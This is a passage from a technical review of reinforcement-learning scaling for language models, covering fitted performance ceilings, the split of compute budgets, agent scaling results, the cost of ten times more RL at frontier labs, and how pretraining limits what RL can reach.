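The first tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds 14.7 percentage points and the second adds 2.9, a fifth as much. The second also takes ten times as many GPU-hours, so each point takes about fifty times as many. A third tenfold increase would add 0.3 points. The mathematics curves that Khatri and colleagues actually fitted bend more sharply than this, with the exponent B mostly between 1.65 and 2.1. With B = 1.9, the second tenfold increase adds about a fortieth as much as the first.

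The long ScaleRL run was easy to forecast because little improvement remained to predict. Under the published fit (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the run had already made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, when the forecast began, and should have made 98% by 100,000. If the model started at a success rate of 0.25, the second half of the run should have added about two percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. The same is true of the shorter ScaleRL runs, which were fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000, and of a run on a larger model, because each fitted curve was about 90% of the way to its ceiling before the forecast started.

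Still, the choice of curve mattered. Khatri and colleagues also fit a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to data from the same 50,000 GPU-hours. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, but the run was leveling off near 0.65. The S-shaped curve correctly showed that performance had almost stopped rising. It is less clear whether it could have shown this at 5,000 GPU-hours.

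### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a baseline recipe. Two of the changes raised the fitted ceiling a lot.

Changing the numerical precision had the larger measured effect. Because of rounding errors, the program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the update. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

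The other was the loss, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates. GRPO and its variant DAPO stop learning from a token once its probability has moved past a set bound. CISPO limits how much such a token counts but keeps learning from it. GSPO compares the new and old probabilities of a whole answer instead of each token. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO. With DAPO, the choice of bound also changed the ceiling.

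Most other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over answers of different lengths, how to normalize advantages, and whether to drop problems the model had already mastered. Running rollouts and updates continuously, instead of in alternating phases, let the run reach a similar ceiling in much less time.

A second set of experiments complicates this division. Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, for 16,000 GPU-hours each. Now every version had nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin of error that they had estimated from three identical runs. Going back to DAPO only slowed the run down, and going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. (On the larger model, the precision fix still helped.)

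The nine-point gain from better precision therefore seems specific to a fragile recipe. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits leave out the first 1,500, so its ceiling of 0.52 was estimated from roughly 2,000 GPU-hours of training. The instability often came from answers that hit the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance usually fell and didn't recover. A badly built run may thus stop improving for reasons unrelated to what the model could learn.

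Other changes raised the ceiling even with the good recipe:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (Cmid), GPU-hours | Exponent (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The larger batches contained 2,048 rollouts instead of 768, and the longer answers could use about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. With either change, the model improved more slowly at first and needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint of its improvement, so a developer relying on a short experiment would have rejected both. The larger model was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

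A developer with ten times more compute would therefore use part of it for a larger model, longer answers or larger batches, which move the run onto a higher curve, rather than only running the standard recipe for ten times longer. In the worked example, soon after the midpoint, running the standard recipe that much longer improves performance too little to justify the compute. If a developer keeps making such changes, its returns to RL compute should diminish more slowly than any one curve in the table suggests.

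### A curve with no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at model size more systematically. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each setup three times. Their measure is the failure rate *L* on 500 held-out problems, and their formula is

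log L = −k · log C + E

where *E* is a constant for each model size. The slope *k* measures how efficiently a model learns. If k were 0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute would cut failures by about a fifth, from 50% to 40%, then 32%, then 25%. Each step adds fewer percentage points than the last, but the improvement never stops short of a perfect score.

Larger models improved faster with more training, though this advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each update took less compute, which allowed more updates. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well, and a formula of the same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

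Tan and colleagues' results and ScaleRL's probably cover different parts of the same curve, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues' runs used up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and they describe performance as improving rapidly over that range. ScaleRL's runs continued until performance leveled off. The shorter runs could not have revealed a ceiling well above the success rates they reached.

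The same study tested how often a model can reuse its training problems. With the total amount of training held constant, a small set repeated up to 25 times worked about as well as a large set seen once. At 100 repetitions the model overfitted, improving on the training problems at the expense of new ones. The longest ScaleRL run made roughly 18 passes through its problems, fewer than 25, so repetition alone probably didn't cause its plateau.

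### Spending a fixed budget

The curve for a single run also depends on how the run divides its compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted compute in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per update × rollouts per problem × updates

A budget of 256,000 rollouts, for example, allows 1,000 updates with 8 rollouts on each of 32 problems, or 125 updates with 64 rollouts on each of 32 problems. The second option makes fewer updates but bases each one on stronger evidence.

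The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, up to a point. With 8 rollouts, performance improved quickly but leveled off early. Larger groups of rollouts improved performance more slowly at first but for longer. On problems that the model could initially solve 30% to 60% of the time, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. A plateau with 8 rollouts is therefore not necessarily the limit of RL, because larger groups can raise performance further.

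Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can hurt another. The model's success rate on some problems it could solve at the start fell to near zero by the end. At the same total compute, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the best group size was smaller than on easy ones. With very large groups, most rollouts went to problems with no successes to learn from, and making more updates on the few problems where the model had begun to succeed worked better. Larger groups mainly increased the number of hard problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts, whereas on easy problems they mainly made it reliable enough to succeed in all four.

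Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from the number of rollouts per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32, and they reduced the number of problems per update to keep the batch the same size. The *IsoCompute Playbook* tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem and often let the batch grow. It also found that with a set of 500 problems instead of 6,000, using 512 rollouts per problem led to overfitting and made the model worse on held-out problems.

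Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, also count the compute used for grading. Comparing a final answer with a known one takes almost no compute, but a model that grades each reasoning step needs its own. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and varied the share of compute that went to weight updates rather than to rollouts and grading. Training reward was highest when that share was about 72% with simple checks and about 45% with a grading model.

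They conclude that no single split is best, which seems right, but their experiments are too small to show how much the split matters. The best accuracy on outside benchmarks ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% across the different kinds of reward. They measured this accuracy on 500 problems, where chance alone produces an error of about two points. Their method for finding a good split from small pilot runs didn't improve held-out performance.

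### Can a ceiling be fitted before a run gets near it?

Early results from a run contain too little information to determine the ceiling of the S-shaped curve. While *C* is much smaller than *Cmid*, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C / Cmid)^B, so a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can look the same as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. The table compares the worked example with a second invented curve whose possible gain and midpoint are both twice as large.

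| GPU-hours | A = 0.61, Cmid = 4,000 | A = 0.97, Cmid = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 28.3% | 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 4,000 | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| 40,000 | 57.7% | 85.0% |
| 400,000 | 60.6% | 95.6% |

The two curves are less than a point apart at 1,000 GPU-hours, a gap that noise could easily hide, but 27 points apart at 40,000. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours could not tell whether the method would end up solving 61% of the problems or 97%.

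Real data show the same problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 updates and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the results. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued to 350 updates, nearly double the compute, to test the forecasts. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code bent downward on several benchmarks, as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

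Their fitted ceilings are even less stable than the forecasts. For the mathematics run, the ceiling on two benchmarks was exactly 100%, the highest value the fitting program allowed. For the other run, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in updates, even though both fits used the same scores. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn that these values don't establish long-run ceilings.

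Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit when they related RL gains to pretraining in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They had enough data to determine the S-shaped curve only for their smallest models, which have 20 million parameters. For the rest, they fitted a straight line only to the period before the curve flattens.

Other evidence suggests that fitted ceilings can be stable. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) refitted the curve for its main run without the last 30% of the data, and the ceiling fell by only 1.6%. Removing a random half of the data changed it by about 1%. That study tracked the cumulative solve rate, which can only rise, so it is smoother than an ordinary success rate. Khatri and colleagues also got ceilings between 0.645 and 0.655 when they changed which part of their longest run they fitted. However, all of these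 fits include plenty of data from beyond the midpoint, where the curve has visibly bent. The fitting program Khatri and colleagues used also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned a value close to 1.

Fitted ceilings are thus fairly reliable for runs that have begun to level off, but nearly useless for runs that are still climbing steadily. Most of the runs that large developers report are still climbing. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite similar gains in the training scores of Meta's Muse Spark model. Such a trend shows that RL was still improving performance at the end of the measured range. It is equally consistent with a plateau just beyond that range and with continued gains over another hundredfold increase in compute.

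Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to the test used to measure it, and some of the flattening occurs because success rates can't exceed 100%. Scores on other tests can also level off sooner. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising while the success rate on problems held out from the training set was still improving.

### Curves for agents

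Experiments like ScaleRL are rare for agents because each rollout is so expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple built 458,752 tasks in which an agent uses software tools over many steps, each with a program that checks the result. The tasks were ready for RL, but running it for every setting would have been "prohibitively expensive", so the researchers had a stronger model solve the tasks and trained 849 smaller models to imitate its solutions. The resulting formula predicted the scores of runs with up to 16 times as much compute as those it was fitted to. The performance of multi-step agents can therefore be predictable, but this result is for supervised fine-tuning, where every training example is already a success.

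The agent results that do involve RL are less detailed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training then accounted for more compute than pretraining. Scores on Cursor's internal coding benchmark kept rising, most of all on difficult tasks. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of a large increase in RL on a commercial agent, and it suggests that more RL keeps helping. But Cursor was advertising a product, and the announcement gives neither the scores themselves nor a fitted curve, so readers can't tell whether the last doubling of compute added five points or half a point.

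Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does include a curve for the company's next model, which started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The model's average score on held-out coding tasks rose steadily throughout RL, as did its best score out of several attempts. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, whereas the ScaleRL runs repeatedly used one set of problems. Fresh tasks remove one possible cause of a plateau, so Cursor's model might keep improving for longer than the ScaleRL curve would suggest, if Cursor can keep supplying new tasks.

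Smaller public experiments cover too little training to show where agents level off. Together AI's agent was solving 42% of its tasks when training ended after 200 updates. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks for coding agents from existing code, compares runs on about 1,000, 3,000 and 5,500 filtered tasks with a run on 8,000 unfiltered ones. It concludes that adding more high-quality tasks helps, but each learning curve covers only 70 updates, while ScaleRL's longest run had more than a hundred times as many.

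The best evidence for multi-step tasks over a much wider range of compute comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small neural networks from scratch on two video games, with no language model involved. The average game score didn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate. They then gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often one agent outscored another on the same level. These ratings rose in a straight line on a logarithmic axis and supported forecasts for up to a hundred times more compute.

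In Craftax, the harder game, each tenfold increase in training added about 224 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with more training would outscore the other about 78% of the time. Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising with skill after a success rate would have flattened. METR's time horizon has the same advantage for language-model agents, but none of these studies plots it against RL compute.

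In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size generally rose with compute but fell over part of the range. They connect the fall to interference between the different skills the game requires, much like the interference between mathematics problems in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, and therefore argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. An agent that has to learn many skills at once could improve in bursts, with flat stretches in between that look like a ceiling.

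## What would ten times more reinforcement learning cost and buy at the largest labs?

If a lab already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining, ten times more RL would multiply the compute for its final training run by 5.5. This multiplier is easy to calculate once RL's current share of compute is known, but the largest labs rarely publish that share. The best-known public estimate of the benefit, based on a few charts from OpenAI, is that the model would improve about as much as if it wrote three times as many tokens per answer.

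That estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that the gains RL could deliver with little compute were nearly over. The main published reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts part of the argument but disputes how large the numbers are.

### Two ways to raise a mathematics score

A reasoning model can score higher because RL taught it to reason better, or because it thinks for longer. Ord separates these effects by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At equal answer length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its gain came from writing answers about 30 times as long, and the older model could not have made good use of that extra length.

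Ord then compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, over a roughly hundredfold range of compute. More inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that the RL line is half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which is two tenfold increases, therefore takes four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much.

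The rounding in this step is fair. If success rates rose in a straight line by 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times more compute. But success rates follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, and the RL graph covers only the middle. Measuring both gains in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) corrects for this and gives about 11,000 times more compute.

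OpenAI's launch video for o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, across o1 and then o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope on the first chart.

Ord also compares whole models, noting that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This matches the expected rate, since half of a tenfold increase on a log scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But Ord infers from this pattern that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, so the GPT-5 comparison can't also confirm the pattern.

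Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the graphs contain few points, and that outsiders don't know the details of the training. Ord's revised preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, had already addressed the first objection. It reproduces a later version of the o1 graphs with relative amounts of compute marked, and these do span a factor of 100. The other two objections stand. Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook*, which compared ways of dividing up rollouts, found that returns to RL depend on how well the training problems suit the base model as well as on total compute. A slope from one company's models on one competition may therefore not apply elsewhere.

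Better algorithms are a bigger problem for the estimate. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as plain GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL compute in 2024, when RL was a small part of its spending. Since then, developers have probably gotten more improvement from each unit of compute, largely through better and more varied training tasks. They have also put much of their effort into new kinds of work rather than improving mathematics and coding as much as possible.

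This makes 10,000 a poor forecast for a lab that keeps improving its methods. It doesn't show that the underlying trend has become twice as steep, because rapid gains within one run stop at that run's ceiling. A better recipe can also shift the whole curve once without making later tenfold increases any more effective.

One likely cause of the shallow slope is that answers get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, ten times as many updates make answers ten times as long and take about a hundred times the compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, this alone halves the slope. Developers can limit the length of answers to a mathematics problem, but they have less room to do so for an agent whose task requires hundreds of steps.

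The o1 graphs also leave out some of the benefits of RL. They cover a test on which the model already had some success, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on such tasks. But RL can also make a model capable of tasks that its predecessor could not do with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI gives many of METR's longer tasks as examples. These new tasks may be worth more to a company selling agents than a higher score on old ones, and their value can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute.

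### From a competition score to a GPT generation

Ord's most striking number is a million. He wants to know how much more RL would produce an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His calculation has three steps:

- Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
- Two earlier studies, by Jones in 2021 and by Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023, estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match 100 times more training compute.
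- A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps of inference. At two steps of RL for each step of inference, that makes six, and 10⁶ is a million.

Ord calls this an educated guess. Jones studied board games, so the second step may not carry over well to language models. The ratio in the third step is part of an exponent, so a small error in it changes the answer a lot. If matching one tenfold step of inference took 1.5 steps of RL instead of two, the answer would fall from a million to about 32,000. If RL and inference were equally effective, it would be 1,000.

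Ord's practical conclusion would hold even if his millionfold figure were far too high. He illustrates that figure with Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data center with 200,000 GPUs. A millionfold increase would require xAI to replace each GPU with five data centers of that size, and the training would use five years of the world's electricity production. If the right number were 1,000 instead, a lab that already splits its compute equally between RL and pretraining would still need about 500 times as much compute for the whole training run. No lab could buy that much soon, so a gain of this size won't come from repeating the same RL on a larger scale.

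A whole generation's improvement could still come from a combination of more RL, better methods and better pretraining. In his essay, Ord treats pretraining as stalled and ends by suggesting that developers may have lost ("may be losing" in the revised version) the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, according to *RL environments and RL for science*, by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) from figures that the company's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

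### What a tenfold increase costs

Let *r* be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If pretraining stays the same and RL grows tenfold, total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

With pretraining set at 1, the results are:

| RL at the start, as a share of pretraining | Total before | Total after | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
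| 20% | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. Whatever the exact figures, early increases in RL cost almost nothing compared with the rest of training. He estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord originally expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5, but in the revised preprint he allows for one or two.

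Ten times more RL can be worth its higher price if the model is used enough. By Ord's estimate, it lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of running it by about 68%. Suppose that pretraining costs $100 million. If RL starts at 1% of that, a tenfold increase costs an extra $9 million and pays for itself if the model would otherwise have cost more than about $13 million to run over its lifetime. If RL starts at 100%, the increase costs an extra $900 million and the break-even point is about $1.3 billion. Another tenfold increase would cost an extra $9 billion and break even at about $13 billion in running costs.

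Labs already operate at the lower end of that range. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July through September 2026. That sum covers research as well as serving customers, who use several models. Still, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning that costs 5.5 times as much could make commercial sense for a heavily used model, even if Ord is right about the returns. A second tenfold increase would be much harder to justify.

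A FLOP costs more in RL than in pretraining, and these sums don't account for that. In RL, chips generate text much of the time, and they perform fewer useful calculations per second than in pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and that RL uses 5% to 20%. (Their appendix gives a still lower range for RL, 1% to 10%.) At the midpoints of the first two ranges, a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining. A lab with equal FLOP in both stages would then spend two-thirds of its training money on RL, and ten times more RL would multiply its total training bill by 7, from 3 units to 21. The factor of 5.5 applies if the two stages start with equal GPU-hours.

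### Are longer answers a lasting expense?

Ord warns that RL creates an ongoing cost because so much of its benefit comes through longer answers. A lab pays for training once and can spread that cost over more customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. An answer that takes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Its example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. At that rate it would fall about fivefold in a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range.

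Several changes are lowering the cost. Developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, find faster ways to run a given model, and teach models to reason more briefly, while newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI imagines an agent that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

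Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that the trend will last. Models below some size may not make good general agents, however well they are trained. Small models that learned from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the savings.

The reply is convincing for older capabilities, but a customer who wants the best agent available today still pays the launch price. Whether that price matters depends on the alternative. A price of $50,000 is high for an answer to a question but low for a project that would take a team of engineers half a year.

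Costs have also fallen partly because of RL. More RL helped o3 match o1's performance with a third of the tokens, which lowered the cost of that level of performance. Some of the savings that Epoch AI sets against Ord's pessimism may therefore have come from larger RL runs.

### How large is the share of reinforcement learning now?

OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the size of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

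The starting point for this forecast was uncertain because models differed so much. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three early reasoning models and two later disclosures from developers.

| Model | RL compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from the technical report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Nvidia's figure of 140,000 GPU-hours |
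| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | a chart in xAI's launch video |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100%, counting all post-training | Cursor's announcement |

The RL stage for Phi-4-reasoning took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Microsoft ran 90 updates, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to 460 million tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the model has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia needed so little compute for RL because they first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger ones.

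Estimates of the amount of RL relative to pretraining differ even for DeepSeek, the most open of the early developers. Khatri and colleagues put RL for R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining in GPU-hours, about a fifth of the percentage Epoch AI estimates for R1. The two estimates cover different models and use different units, but a tenfold increase in RL would multiply the combined total for pretraining and RL by about 1.3 under the first estimate and 2.5 under the second.

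The last two rows suggest that some developers reached the predicted crossover on time or early. xAI showed its chart in July 2025, two months after the forecast. Cursor's disclosure is weak evidence about budgets at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because Cursor specializes in coding and has built at least one of its models on another company's base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's article, nevertheless cites it as evidence that post-training now exceeds pretraining at frontier labs in general. In late 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but had not quite reached it.

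Anthropic has since provided an upper limit. Sam McCandlish later clarified that his limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but this doesn't show how much of that compute went to RL. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more.

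For the models under the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, RL can't have used more than about 170 times the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that increasing spending on RL from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP at pretraining's efficiency. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less computation than that in their final runs, but because RL is less efficient, those runs could have cost more than the same number of FLOP in pretraining.

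Outsiders can at least see that costs have risen. Lambert says that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming unaffordable for researchers outside the big companies, as pretraining became in early 2023.

The predicted slowdown in capability hasn't arrived. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, and nostalgebraist observed that Anthropic's models had been improving faster since late 2025. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if most of their progress came from better data and algorithms, and the modest size of most Claude training runs suggests that it did. Some of the improvement also came from better pretraining, so continued progress doesn't show that returns to RL compute have held up.

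### Fitting the next tenfold increase into a budget

The final training run accounts for only part of what a lab spends on developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

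One more tenfold increase is therefore much easier to fund than the factor of 5.5 implies. Suppose a lab spends 100 units on research compute, with 5 going to pretraining its final model, 5 to RL on that model, and 90 to everything else. Ten times more RL adds 45 units, or 45%, to the budget. A second tenfold increase adds another 450 and takes the budget from 145 to 595, about four times as much. The first increase would take more than 45 units if the lab also had to run larger experiments to check that its recipe still works, because training methods that succeed in small runs sometimes fail in large ones.

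A lab might also do well to give RL a growing share of its training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes a formula that predicts performance from model size, pretraining data and RL compute. Shen, Li and colleagues used it to simulate 260 budgets for each model size, with 400 ways of splitting each budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew. If RL scaled as badly relative to pretraining as Ord estimates, one would expect that share to shrink. But the largest simulated budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of McCandlish's limit, and the researchers extrapolated the results from the formula instead of training the models. Their finding is a reason to doubt Ord's ratio at small scale, but only weak evidence about the largest labs.

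The speed of further increases is easier to estimate. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. If RL keeps a constant share of that spending and prices don't change, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI. The tenfold increase between o1 and o3 took four months. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, and limits on the growth of total compute would lengthen it. A lab that still uses only a small share of its compute for RL could move faster by shifting compute from other uses.

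## How far does pretraining limit what reinforcement learning can reach?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on task success can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so pretraining largely determines where RL can start, but it limits the end result less. RL can turn a success that comes once in hundreds of attempts into one that comes nearly every time, and an agent that performs each step reliably can finish long tasks it would almost never have completed before. Researchers dispute whether that counts as a new ability, but experiments on chess, mathematics and coding suggest that RL achieves more when it starts from a better base model.

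### Hundreds of attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for a hard limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if RL teaches a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve even in very many attempts. They therefore compared pass@k before and after RL, with *k* running into the hundreds. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion) with versions that other groups had trained with RL. They made similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics with images, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

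The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one of the group's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

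Some correct answers in mathematics are lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one sound solution. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods only make it better at finding the ones it has.

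### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k stays flat

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before RL, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance on the other two. If its chance on a problem is *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the ten problems gives:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL: eight problems at 10% | 8% | 45.6% | 79.9% |
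| After RL: the same eight at 60% | 48% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| After RL: seven at 70%, one lost | 49% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Raising the success rate on the eight problems to 60% makes the model six times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but doesn't enable it to solve any new problems. If training also lowers the success rate on one problem to zero, pass@1 still rises about sixfold, but the original model solves more problems when given 64 attempts at each. This can happen because an update that helps with one problem sometimes hurts another, as the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments showed.

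Even if RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model can already reach, it could still improve performance a lot. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that each trained model's pass@1 was over 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

### Longer training

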